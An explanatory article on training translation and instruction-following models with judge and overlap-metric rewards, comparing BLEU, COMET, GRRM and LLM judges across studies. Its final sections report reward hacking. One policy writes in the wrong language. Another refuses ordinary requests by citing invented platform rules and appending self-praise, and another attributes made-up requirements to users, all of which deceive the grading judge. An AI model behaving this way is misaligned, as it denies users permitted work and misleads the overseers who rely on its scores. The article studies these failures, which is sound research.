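Training with the same COMETKiwi reward raised BLEU by 8.4 points for the smaller model and lowered it by 8.1 for the larger one, leaving them with almost the same score. The reward seems to have led both models towards similar wording, which was better than the small model's poor original translations but further from the references than the large model's original ones. BLEU also rose for the small model and fell for the large one in Chinese-to-English translation.

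Supervised training accounts for part of the XCOMET gain too. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B model on the references in the same dataset, and it scored 74.29 on XCOMET. Training with the mixed reward gave a score 6.5 points higher than the untrained model's, but only 2.1 points higher than this simpler method's.

### Ranking translations together

GRPO learns nothing from tied rewards, and ties are common when a judge gives many translations the maximum score. Yang, Cheng and colleagues found that judges often do this when they see one translation at a time. DeepSeek-R1 gave the maximum score to 19–47% of translations, depending on the dataset, when it scored them individually, and to 3–13% when it scored them in groups. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share fell from 28–64% to 22–40%.

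A restaurant offer shows how comparing translations can help a judge score them. In the Chinese text, meals cost 75% of the usual price. One translation correctly has "25% off" and another wrongly has "75% off". DeepSeek-R1 gave both 10 out of 10 when it scored them separately. When it saw them together, it gave the correct translation 10 and the wrong translation 1.

GRRM (Group Relative Reward Model) is a 7-billion-parameter model that reads the source and up to four translations, writes a comparison, ranks them and gives each a score. Yang, Cheng and colleagues first trained it to imitate Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts on about 18,800 Chinese–English examples. They then used reinforcement learning to improve its ranking accuracy:

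$$R_{\text{acc}}=\frac{1}{\binom{G}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\mathbb{1}\left[\operatorname{sgn}(r_i-r_j)=\operatorname{sgn}(q_i-q_j)\right]$$

Here *G* is the number of translations, *r*<sub>i</sub> is GRRM's score for translation *i*, *q*<sub>i</sub> is that translation's score in the training labels, and sgn gives the sign of a difference. Suppose the correct order is *A*, *B*, *C*, and GRRM ties *A* with *B* but puts both above *C*. GRRM gets two of the three pairs right, so its ranking reward is 0.67. A second term rewards it for getting the sizes of the gaps right.

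Across six outside test sets, GRRM ordered 64.4% of pairs correctly, compared with 48.6% for a model of the same size that scores each translation separately and 40.0% for random scores. This measure counts a predicted tie as an error unless the labels also tie, so it penalises coarse scores heavily.

GRRM's lead over COMETKiwi-XXL, which averaged 60.2%, comes entirely from Seed-X-Challenge, a collection of idioms, slang and technical terms. On the five human-rated sets, COMETKiwi-XXL averages 62.8% and GRRM 62.5%. On Seed-X-Challenge, GRRM gets 73.9% and COMETKiwi-XXL 46.7%. Each pair in Seed-X-Challenge contains an expert translation and a machine translation, and the expert's is presumed to be better. GRRM may therefore be especially useful for difficult expressions but no better in general at matching human ratings.

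Yang, Cheng and colleagues then used GRRM as the reward for training a translation model, with four samples per input. For English into seven European languages, BLEURT rose from 57.14 to 64.65, and the score given by DeepSeek-R1 rose from 67.91 to 83.86. MetricX-24, where lower is better, improved from 6.02 to 3.41. DeepSeek-R1 was a held-out judge, since GRRM was trained on Gemini's labels.

But the starting model had supervised training only in Chinese and English, and it did worse on the seven languages than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which scored 58.72 on BLEURT and 72.51 with DeepSeek-R1 as judge. In another experiment, the starting model had supervised training in all the languages and translated without first writing out its reasoning. Its BLEURT score was already 63.24, and training with GRRM raised it by only 0.16 points, while the score from another held-out judge, gpt-oss-120b, rose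 by 3.55.

The judges' scores and BLEURT also diverge on translation into English. For Chinese to English, DeepSeek-R1's score rose by 4.5 points and BLEURT by 0.3. For German to English, gpt-oss-120b's score rose by 5.2 points while BLEURT fell by 1.3. Either the judges' scores reflect improvements that BLEURT doesn't measure, or they reflect qualities that matter less to people. We can't be sure which, because no one collected human ratings of these translations.

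To examine this disagreement, Yang, Cheng and colleagues compared their GRRM-trained translator on Seed-X-Challenge with SeedX-PPO, a model of the same size with higher BLEURT scores. Two further judges, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, both preferred the GRRM-trained translator. With GPT-5.6 Luna as judge, it had 123 wins and 67 losses for Chinese to English, but a nearly even 97 wins and 92 losses for English to Chinese.

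The two judges agreed with each other but disagreed with BLEURT on 91 examples, preferring the GRRM-trained system in 71 and SeedX-PPO in 20. Yang, Cheng and colleagues inspected representative cases and found errors such as wrong numbers, reversed meanings and invented content, which suggests that some of BLEURT's rankings were mistaken.

The GRRM study also used GRRM for reranking and reported the average quality of unselected samples, a control that the CSEM study lacked. For the supervised model without reasoning, BLEURT averaged 65.55 with beam search, 63.69 with ordinary sampling, and 65.12 when GRRM chose the best of four samples. GRRM's selection thus recovered 1.43 of the 1.86 points lost by sampling instead of using beam search.

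### A reward model that accepted the wrong language

Yang, Cheng and colleagues trained the same translation model with several rewards. The table shows BLEURT scores and scores from gpt-oss-120b. The preference model was trained on pairs of translations but scores them one at a time. The separate-scoring model is the generative reward model that ranked translations less well than GRRM.

| Reward | Chinese to English: BLEURT | Judge | English to Chinese: BLEURT | Judge | English to seven languages: BLEURT | Judge |
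|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised model) | 67.07 | 85.50 | 59.99 | 76.80 | 57.14 | 65.71 |
| BLEURT | 68.71 | 88.21 | 67.09 | 85.52 | 66.55 | 82.00 |
| COMETKiwi | 68.69 | 88.78 | 65.28 | 84.50 | 61.44 | 75.40 |
| Preference model | 68.06 | 88.86 | 60.20 | 76.99 | 56.53 | 64.93 |
| Separate-scoring model | 68.63 | 89.01 | 44.28 | 45.54 | 27.53 | 8.15 |
| GRRM | 67.41 | 89.85 | 64.80 | 87.91 | 64.65 | 83.86 |

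With the separate-scoring model as the reward, the translator often produced English instead of the target language. Its reward quickly rose almost to the maximum during training, but the judge's score on the seven European languages fell from 65.71 to 8.15. A repeat with a translator that did not reason first ended the same way, with a score of 7.13.

The Chinese-to-English results do not show this failure because English is the correct output language there. The reward would have appeared to work well in a study that tested only translation into English. BLEURT or a held-out judge can easily detect the failure, but only if the tests include other target languages.

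Scoring translations separately, which Yang, Cheng and colleagues blame, can't be the whole explanation, because COMETKiwi also scores each translation alone and without a reference, and it improved the translator in every direction tested. A judge that compares translations can easily detect an English output next to a German one. But if all four samples are in English, it must still rank them, and GRPO reinforces the one ranked highest. GRRM presumably worked because it penalised English outputs while they were still uncommon. SSR-Zero's instruction to give 0 for the wrong language is another possible safeguard. A later section covers WALAR and RIVAL, two systems designed to be harder to exploit.

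In the table, the preference model's results for English into other languages are close to the supervised model's, though the paper also calls them catastrophic. The damage was clearer on Seed-X-Challenge from English to Chinese, where the judge's score fell from 74.30 to 66.91. With the translator that did not reason first, the preference model did almost as well as GRRM.

For the seven European languages, using BLEURT as the reward raised the judge's score 90% as much as using GRRM did. Unlike GRRM, however, BLEURT needs a reference for every training sentence.

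### When a lower BLEU score means paraphrase

Li and colleagues addressed the BLEU question directly. Their system, SRAT, can reason about a sentence, search for information, or translate it immediately. Half of its quality reward comes from COMET and half from an LLM judge. There is also a large penalty for bad formatting and a small one for long output. For idioms, the judge rates only how well the translation conveys the idiom, while for other texts it rates the whole translation without a reference.

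Before reinforcement learning, Li and colleagues gave the model supervised training on the best 40% of its own translations that used retrieved information. This table tracks SRAT through training on English-to-Chinese translation of encyclopedic text. CSC, a rival system, looks up information for every input and learns from reference translations. MQM here is an LLM judge's error score, and values closer to zero are better.

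| System | BLEU | COMET | LLM judge, same prompt as reward | MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, untrained | 45.74 | 0.867 | 0.856 | −11.27 |
| CSC | 55.42 | 0.880 | 0.920 | −5.40 |
| SRAT after supervised training | 55.34 | 0.875 | 0.918 | −5.45 |
| SRAT after reinforcement learning | 52.37 | 0.888 | 0.939 | −4.58 |

Reinforcement learning lowered SRAT's BLEU score by 3 points and raised all its other scores, though its final BLEU score is still well above the untrained model's. On Chinese-to-English idioms, BLEU fell by only 0.3 points and MQM improved from −3.95 to −2.74. On every task, one of the two rival systems trained on references had the highest BLEU score.

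Li and colleagues argue that this is to be expected because the reward did not include BLEU, supervised training favours wording close to the references, and BLEU can penalise a good paraphrase. In one example, CSC matched most of the reference's wording but used the wrong Chinese term for *jōseki*, a standard sequence of moves in Go, and scored 68.6 on BLEU. SRAT used the correct term but worded the rest differently, and scored 42.9.

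A more faithful translation can lose BLEU points for including something the reference leaves out. In a sentence about the biblical Epistle of Jude, the English mentions "James the Just", but the Chinese reference translates only "James". SRAT kept "the Just", while CSC got James's name wrong but scored 19 BLEU points higher.

These examples show that the explanation is possible, but Li and colleagues chose them to illustrate it. Another example, which they present as a success, shows why content still needs checking. The source names the film director Woody Allen, but a version of SRAT without retrieval called him "Liv Ullmann", and SRAT with retrieval called him "Liv Tyler". The second translation is supposed to be better because it translates an idiom correctly. The judge gave the first translation 4 out of 5 for the idiom, and COMET gave that translation 0.816. A reward that rates only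 the idiom cannot penalise the wrong name, and COMET apparently penalised it only weakly.

The size of the fall in BLEU can't tell us whether content is missing. A fall from 55.34 to 52.37 is a reduction of 5.4%, which the brevity penalty alone could cause. If SRAT's translations were originally as long as the references and their n-gram precision did not change, leaving out about 5% of the text would be enough:

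$$e^{\,1-1/0.948}\approx0.946\approx\frac{52.37}{55.34}$$

If the length stayed the same, a 5.4% fall in average precision from rewording would give the same BLEU score, so it would help to report the brevity penalty and the precision separately. A larger brevity penalty could mean that content is missing, though a concise translation can also be shorter. Similar lengths would make widespread omissions less likely, but the translation could still have wrong names, false additions or a missing "not".

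SRAT's length penalty is another reason to check. It applies to outputs longer than 256 tokens, and an extra 174 tokens lower the reward by about 0.017. That is as much as reinforcement learning raised the average of COMET and the judge's score in the table above. The model can use fewer tokens by reasoning less, so the penalty doesn't force it to shorten its translations.

Human ratings provide the most direct support for the paraphrase explanation. Twenty native Chinese speakers marked errors in translations of 32 English texts, without knowing which system had produced them. The average total penalty was 1.94 points for SRAT, 3.56 for CSC and 6.32 for the untrained model. For accuracy, a category that includes omissions, SRAT's penalty was 0.81 and CSC's was 1.30. If SRAT's lower BLEU mainly reflected missing content, its accuracy penalty should have been higher than CSC's. But the sample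 is small, the annotators were student volunteers, and the results don't separate omissions from mistranslations.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues kept the translator, Claude Sonnet 4.6, unchanged and trained only a separate model that decides when and what to search. On English-to-Chinese encyclopedic text, BLEU rose from 53.54 to 61.10, and the judge's MQM score improved from −1.85 to −1.62. Better information raised both scores, which suggests that SRAT's BLEU fell because reinforcement learning changed how its translator words sentences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also the default judge, so it may have favoured its own translations, but this can't explain the rise in BLEU.

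For the 7B model in MT-R1-Zero, adding BLEU to the COMETKiwi reward kept about two thirds of the XCOMET gain and turned an 8-point fall in BLEU into a 10-point rise, so much of the fall was avoidable. Retraining SRAT with BLEU in its reward could test whether its freer wording is useful. If people rated the new translations as highly as the old ones, the freer wording would have brought no benefit, but if they rated them lower, BLEU would be penalising useful changes.

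Li and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek 3.2 score several of the systems, and both judges ranked SRAT first on every measure. On English-to-German translation of encyclopedic text, SRAT's lead over CSC with the reward's own prompt was 0.037 according to Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.017 according to Opus 4.8 and 0.019 according to DeepSeek 3.2. DeepSeek 3.2's smaller figure may be due to its narrower range of scores, but Opus 4.8 doesn't have a narrower range, so part of SRAT's lead on this text may be specific to Sonnet 4.6.

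### Direction of change on each measure

The table compares each trained system with the baseline in the second column. "Up" always means better, and a dash means there is no result to compare.

| System and task | Baseline | Overlap metric | Learned metric | LLM judge | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF, summaries | Supervised model | – | – | – | Up |
| CSEM, reference-free reward, German to English | Before reinforcement learning | Down | Up | Up, but the judge labelled the reward's training data | Up, within likely error |
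| MT-R1-Zero 3B, COMETKiwi reward | Untrained model | Up | Up | – | – |
| MT-R1-Zero 7B, COMETKiwi reward | Untrained model | Down | Up | – | – |
| MT-R1-Zero 7B, COMETKiwi and BLEU | Untrained model | Up, but part of the reward | Up | – | – |
| SSR-Zero 7B | Untrained model | – | Up | – | – |
| SSR-X-Zero 7B | Instruction-tuned model | – | Up | Up, held out | – |
| GRRM, English to seven languages | Supervised model | – | Up | Up, held out | – |
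| GRRM, German to English | Supervised model | – | Down | Up, held out | – |
| Separate-scoring model, English to seven languages | Supervised model | – | Down | Down, held out | – |
| SRAT, English to Chinese | Untrained model | Up | Up | Up | Up, 32 texts |
| SRAT, English to Chinese encyclopedic text | CSC | Down | Up | Up | Up, 32 texts, half of them idioms |

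## The reverse test: using an overlap metric as the reward

Training on a judge's scores often lowers BLEU, even when people prefer the new text. The reverse test uses BLEU or ROUGE as the reward and measures the effect on judge scores and human ratings. In the CSEM study's small comparison of rewards, the translation model trained on BLEU had the highest BLEU score and the lowest human rating. Older experiments found similar results, but a 2025 study of general instruction following did not.

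### Early translation and summarisation systems

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) tested this on a large scale. BLEU works poorly on single sentences, so the paper used a related score called GLEU as the reward. GLEU compares runs of one to four tokens. It calculates the share of the output's runs that match the reference and the share of the reference's runs that match the output, then takes the lower of the two.

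In the drug label example from the first section, the near-copy without "not" shares 20 runs with the reference, which has 30, so its GLEU is 0.67. The correct paraphrase shares only 3 and gets 0.10, so a policy that sampled both translations would learn to prefer the dangerous one.

The researchers first trained their models by maximum likelihood, then continued training on a weighted sum of the GLEU reward and the likelihood objective. BLEU rose from 38.95 to 39.92 for English to French and fell slightly, from 24.67 to 24.60, for English to German. For the human evaluation, they combined eight English-to-French models into one system. Reward training raised this system's BLEU from 40.35 to 41.16, but its average human score went from 4.46 to 4.44 on a scale from 0 to 6.

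They gave three possible reasons: 500 sentences may be too few, raters may not notice a gain of 0.8 BLEU points, or BLEU may not match what people value. They left reward training out of their experiments on Google's production data.

The GLEU reward seemed to teach the model to translate the whole sentence. Google's decoder has two adjustments that discourage it from stopping early or skipping parts of the source. On the development set, these raised BLEU by up to 1.1 points before reward training but by only 0.2 points afterwards. The researchers attribute the smaller gain to GLEU penalising missing and superfluous content, so that the trained model needed less correction.

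In summarisation, using an overlap metric as the reward clearly made the output worse. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a news summariser with ROUGE-L as the reward. For 100 articles, five people rated each summary on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
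| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The summariser trained only on the reward had the highest ROUGE scores in the table and the lowest human ratings. Its summaries often ended in fragments. One, about a Formula 1 race, includes "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." and credits Jenson Button with Hamilton's results. That summary scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.6 for the likelihood-trained model's summary of the same article. When Paulus and colleagues tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length.

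The CSEM study later combined the reward with the likelihood loss. This solved the readability problem, probably because the likelihood loss favours complete sentences like those in the references.

Later summarisers limited ROUGE's influence in other ways. *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) used reinforcement learning to choose which sentences to rewrite, so the reward did not directly shape the wording. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) added rewards for important content and logical entailment. People preferred both systems to an earlier summariser, but that comparison doesn't isolate the reward's effect. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) reports that human raters judged summaries significantly more relevant when a learned metric supplied the reward.

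### How often BLEU agrees with human preferences

In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) returned to BLEU with modern LLMs and general instructions, such as requests for advice, stories or code. They first took about 900 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena for which a user had chosen the better one. The dataset has no reference answers, so they had LLMs write them. They then counted how often the user's preferred answer had the higher BLEU score.

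| Scorer | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| BLEU, five references from strong LLMs | 74.2% |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 60.9% |
| Always choosing the longer answer | 65.1% |
| Reward model, 8B | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27B | 77.6% |

The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the 27B reward model instead of 77.6%. With so few pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about three points, so BLEU with good references comes close to the reward models. BLEU reached more than 72% with a single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With references from the weakest model, it did worse than choosing the longer answer.

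Gemini's references probably did worse because they were 4.5 times as long as the answers, while Claude's were 1.6 times as long. BLEU's agreement with users fell as the difference in length between references and answers grew.

Much of the judgement in this method comes from the LLM that writes the references, since BLEU only measures how closely an answer matches what that strong model wrote. The method resembles a distilled evaluator, except that the LLM supplies reference answers instead of ratings. Claude's references for 50,000 instructions cost $237, and computing BLEU was up to 48 times faster than running the 8B reward model. BLEU did poorly on mathematics and reasoning, where correct answers can look very different.

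### Training on BLEU

For training, Chang and colleagues drew 50,000 instructions, mostly writing tasks, from Tülu 3, an open collection that includes reference answers. People wrote 45% of these references and LLMs wrote the rest. Each generator first answered all the instructions, then was trained on the 5,000 whose answers had the lowest BLEU scores.

In a smaller test with 1,000 instructions, Qwen2.5-7B reached an average benchmark score of 45.3 after training on the hardest instructions, 40.7 after training on random ones and 33.4 after training on the easiest. The untrained model scored 34.3, so the easiest instructions made it slightly worse, although the paper claims an improvement in every case.

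The main experiment used GRPO with eight answers per instruction and either BLEU or the 8B reward model as the reward. The table gives the average score on four benchmarks of user instructions, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. The Llama model had some supervised training before the experiment.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO, random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
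| GRPO, BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO, reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Supervised, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Supervised, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| Developer's own instruction-tuned version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

An overlap reward can raise an LLM judge's scores. Training with BLEU as the reward achieved 89% of the reward model's gain with the larger Qwen model, 61% with the smaller one, and slightly more than the full gain with Llama. Random rewards helped little or did harm, so the gains did not come from the training procedure alone.

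On these benchmarks, supervised training on the same references did as well as or better than reinforcement learning with BLEU when both ran for the same number of steps.

The choice of references affected training even more than agreement with users. In the 1,000-instruction test, the generator scored 45.3 when trained with the Tülu 3 references, 42.4 with Claude's and 34.6 with Gemini's, the last hardly better than no training. Gemini's references averaged 670 tokens, but the generator could write at most 512, so even its longest answers would usually have received a brevity penalty.

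High agreement with users did not guarantee better training either. The average of BLEU and the reward model's score had higher agreement than each alone, but using it as the reward led to a benchmark score of 43.9, compared with 45.3 for BLEU alone.

### Human preferences and factual accuracy

Two of the paper's co-authors compared the two 7B models' answers to 120 prompts without knowing which model was trained on BLEU and which on the reward model. One judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of cases, and the other in 52.5%. Chang and colleagues conclude that the two models are equally good.

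However, this measure counts every tie in BLEU's favour. The second annotator preferred the reward model's version in 47.5% of cases. If that annotator also called more than 5% of the pairs ties, the BLEU-trained model lost more often than it won. The annotators also often disagreed. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.34 on the 63 pairs where both chose a winner.

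Chang and colleagues then checked facts with VeriScore, a program that extracts claims from an answer and compares them with web search results. On three sets of questions, the share of supported claims was 3 to 8 percentage points higher for the BLEU-trained model than for the one trained on the reward model. VeriScore's overall score, which also depends on how many supported claims an answer contains, was higher on two of the sets and almost the same on the third. This makes sense if the references are accurate, because BLEU rewards answers that use the same names and numbers as the references.

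But a true claim may not answer the question. When asked the age of the world's oldest living person, the BLEU-trained model gave a wrong birth date and no age, then added that she had lived through two world wars. VeriScore marked at least 13 of the answer's 19 claims as supported.

### A study in which ROUGE-L did worse

Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable conclusion about overlap rewards in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*. Both studies come largely from the University of Maryland, and Yapei Chang is an author of both. This one trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to write long answers, using GRPO with four rewards.

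The four rewards were ROUGE-L, BERTScore, GRM-Llama-3B (a reward model that doesn't use references), and PrefBERT, a 150-million-parameter evaluator trained on 19,000 answers with quality ratings. Like ROUGE-L, PrefBERT reads the reference and the answer but not the prompt, so the two differ only in how they compare the texts. GPT-4 rated the results from 1 to 5, and four of the authors rated answers to 150 prompts on the same scale.

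| Model | GPT-4 rating | Human rating | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| GRM-Llama-3B | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| Supervised training | 2.59 | 1.93 | 146 |

Training with ROUGE-L as the reward lowered GPT-4's rating of the answers, and training with PrefBERT raised it. ROUGE-L lowered the rating more for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, from 3.21 to 2.62. With GRM-Llama-3B as the reward, the answers became so long that people disliked them, though GPT-4 still rated them highly. A preference-based reward is therefore not always better than an overlap metric.

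PrefBERT's overall human rating is 3.36, but its ratings on the three datasets are 3.55, 3.60 and 3.50, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. A simple average of the dataset ratings gives 3.55 for PrefBERT, 3.27 for the untrained model and 3.20 for ROUGE-L. By that calculation, PrefBERT has a much larger lead than in the overall ratings, and training with ROUGE-L made the answers slightly worse instead of slightly better.

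Li, Chang and colleagues suggest that ROUGE-L was too weak a training signal, because the reward rose by only 0.05 during training. An earlier draft, *Self-Improvement of Open-Ended and Long-Form Responses via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, gives the example of a prompt that asks for 66 words about a petition to save *The Exorcist*. ROUGE-L scores a 688-word answer at 0.06 and a 58-word answer at 0.08, while PrefBERT scores them at 0.45 and 0.82.

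GRPO rescales the rewards in each group, so a gap this small between ROUGE-L scores is harmful only if it is mostly due to chance. That seems likely here, because the reference names television channels and a campaign organiser that no one could infer from the prompt.

### Why the two studies disagree

The choice of overlap metric probably isn't the main reason. In the BLEUBERI study, ROUGE-L agreed with users about as often as BLEU did, and BERTScore worked nearly as well as BLEU as a reward. Selecting hard instructions can't fully explain the difference either, because BLEU also improved the 7B model when the instructions were chosen at random.

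The references differed much more. Li, Chang and colleagues used Reddit answers, outputs from an older OpenAI model, and web documents with prompts that an LLM had invented to match. Supervised training on these references lowered GPT-4's rating of the model by a full point, which suggests that they were worse than what the model could already write. Supervised training on the Tülu 3 references usually raised the judge's scores. An overlap reward also pulls the generator towards the references, so it should help only when they are better than the generator's own answers.

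The starting models also differed. Chang and colleagues began with models that had little or no instruction tuning, and these still performed well below the developers' instruction-tuned versions after training on BLEU. Li, Chang and colleagues began with an instruction-tuned model, which had less to gain. When an answer's wording differs from the reference, the difference is more likely to be a fault if the answer comes from a weak model than from a strong one.

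Both studies relied mainly on LLM judges and used their own authors as human raters, so the evaluators are unlikely to explain the disagreement.

### What an overlap reward prevents and what it misses

An overlap reward prevents some failures that occur with LLM judges, such as translations into the wrong language. Self-praise in the output also doesn't raise the reward, because the reference contains none, and with BLEU any padding lowers the score.

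Other faults lower BLEU only slightly. A dropped clause can go unpenalised if extra words elsewhere keep the answer long enough. After training on BLEU, the smaller Qwen model began 52% of its answers with "Certainly!", although the word appears in fewer than 1% of the references. Chang and colleagues attribute this to GRPO amplifying a habit of the original model, not to reward hacking. One unnecessary word hardly changes the BLEU score of a long answer, so the reward does little to stop such habits from becoming more frequent.

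The main limitation of an overlap reward is that it gives no credit for valid wording missing from the references. More references help, because an n-gram can match any of them. Adding the correct paraphrase of the drug label as a second reference would raise the paraphrase's BLEU score from 0 to 100. But it would also raise the score of the near-copy without "not" from 61 to 69, because the new reference is as short as the near-copy and removes its brevity penalty. BLEU would still treat the missing "not" like any other missing word.

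## How a policy learns to satisfy the judge instead of the task

BLEU's errors follow from its formula, so it predictably gives almost no penalty for a missing "not". An LLM judge's errors are much harder to predict, and the policy may learn to exploit them before developers notice them. To study this, researchers need to know the true quality of the outputs throughout training. Enough human ratings would be very expensive, so most experiments use a strong model instead.

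### A gold judge and a weaker training judge

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced the design that later experiments follow. A strong scorer, the gold judge, labels a set of outputs, and a weaker model, the training judge, learns from those labels. The policy trains on the training judge's scores alone, while both judges score its outputs at regular intervals. If the training judge's score rises and the gold judge's score falls, the policy is exploiting errors in the training judge that the gold judge doesn't share.

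The gold judge in the 2022 study was a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which outputs a number rather than text. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to user instructions. The training judges had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues optimised GPT-3 models against the training judges using either reinforcement learning with PPO or reranking, which they call best-of-*n*.

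### The over-optimisation curve

With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimisation. They found that the gold score depends on how far the policy has moved from its starting point, measured by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

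*R* is the gain in the gold score. A larger α means a larger gain, and a larger β means that the judge's errors outweigh the improvement sooner. Each formula peaks where its derivative is zero.

| | Best-of-*n* | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance *d* at the peak | α/(2β) | *e*<sup>α/β − 1</sup> |
| Gain at the peak | α²/(4β) | β*e*<sup>α/β − 1</sup> |
| Distance at which the gain is gone | α/β | *e*<sup>α/β</sup> |

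Best-of-*n* loses its whole gain at twice the peak distance, where the KL divergence is four times what it was at the peak. Reinforcement learning loses it at about 2.7 times the peak distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

Reranking seldom gets that far. The KL divergence of best-of-*n* is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 2.9 for 50 candidates, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold score peaks at a divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 candidates. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion candidates. Reinforcement learning can move much further from the initial policy.

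Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails near the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

Larger training judges had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, but judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 hardly did better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) repeats the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold judge and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The results fit a curve that grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which rises by only 40% over this range.

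In the 2022 experiments, the gold score at any given KL divergence was the same with or without a KL penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings.

If the training judge's errors were only normally distributed noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the judge's score but would never fall, as derived in an earlier section. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to outputs unlike those the training judge learned from. For example, a judge may learn that longer answers are better, which is true of ordinary answers but not of extremely long ones. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to actively manipulate a judge, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

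True quality often rises and then falls as optimisation continues, but not always. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis of reranking and related methods in which true quality can also improve throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The pattern depends on whether the judge's errors favour the outputs that optimisation makes more common.

### Training judges that score without reasoning

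Liu and colleagues updated the design to use LLM judges. Their gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, reasoned at length before scoring each answer from 0 to 9. They then trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on about 164,000 of these scored answers to predict the score without reasoning.

These judges then provided the rewards for training three policies: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Training used GRPO with eight samples per instruction and lasted up to 1,200 steps. Both judges scored the policies' answers to 1,000 held-out instructions during training.

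Liu and colleagues had already added some defences to the judges' prompt, because policies in preliminary runs had produced text that manipulated the judge. They marked where each answer began and ended, and told the judge to treat any adversarial content as a sign of very poor quality.

Most of the policies eventually received the maximum score of 9 from their training judge, but all of them scored badly with the gold judge by the end. As in the 2022 study, a larger training judge raised the peak gold score and delayed its fall, but even the 14B judge didn't prevent it.

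Two common safeguards also failed to prevent reward hacking. Liu and colleagues gave the 14B judge a rubric that the gold judge had written for each instruction. They also trained the Llama policy with KL penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and the gold judge's evaluations showed similar reward hacking at every weight.

### Reasoning judges and invented rules

Liu and colleagues also trained judges that reason before they score. These judges first learned to reproduce the gold judge's reasoning as well as its scores. They then went through reinforcement learning with the reward

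$$1-\frac{(\hat s-s)^2}{81}$$

where *s* is the gold score and ŝ is the score the judge predicted. A prediction of 6 for an answer with a gold score of 8 earns about 0.95. This second stage mainly taught the judges to finish their replies properly. Before it, 5–10% of their replies were malformed, and afterwards less than 1% were.

With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score rose along with the training judge's score, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. With a reasoning judge of 1.7 billion parameters, the gold score eventually fell, though less severely than with a non-reasoning judge of the same size.

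The late jump in the gold score came from a strategy of refusing requests, not from better answers. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs of the Llama policy trained with the 4B judge and found the same strategy throughout. The policy refuses an ordinary request, such as one for a short essay, claiming that the platform's rules forbid it. It marks its answer as finished, then adds a favourable assessment of the refusal and a made-up rule that prohibits exactly what the user asked for.

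In a published example, the gold judge accepted the invented rule as genuine, called the refusal correct, found nothing adversarial and gave the response a 9. Liu and colleagues rewrote the judge's prompt several times and tried rules aimed at this pattern, but the gold judge still failed to detect it.

The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark where a different judge, GPT-4.1, compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, between o3 (92.4%) and DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%). A 70-billion-parameter model built on Llama 3.1 scored 36.4%. On the benchmark's harder prompts, which include programming and mathematics, the policy scored only 39.1%. The two Qwen policies scored lower than the Llama policy, which Liu and colleagues attribute to differences between the starting models.

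A Llama policy trained with a pairwise reasoning judge did even better, with 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts. Its outputs attribute extra requirements to the user and then meet them. GPT-4.1 tended to accept these as real and mark down the other answer, which was written without them.

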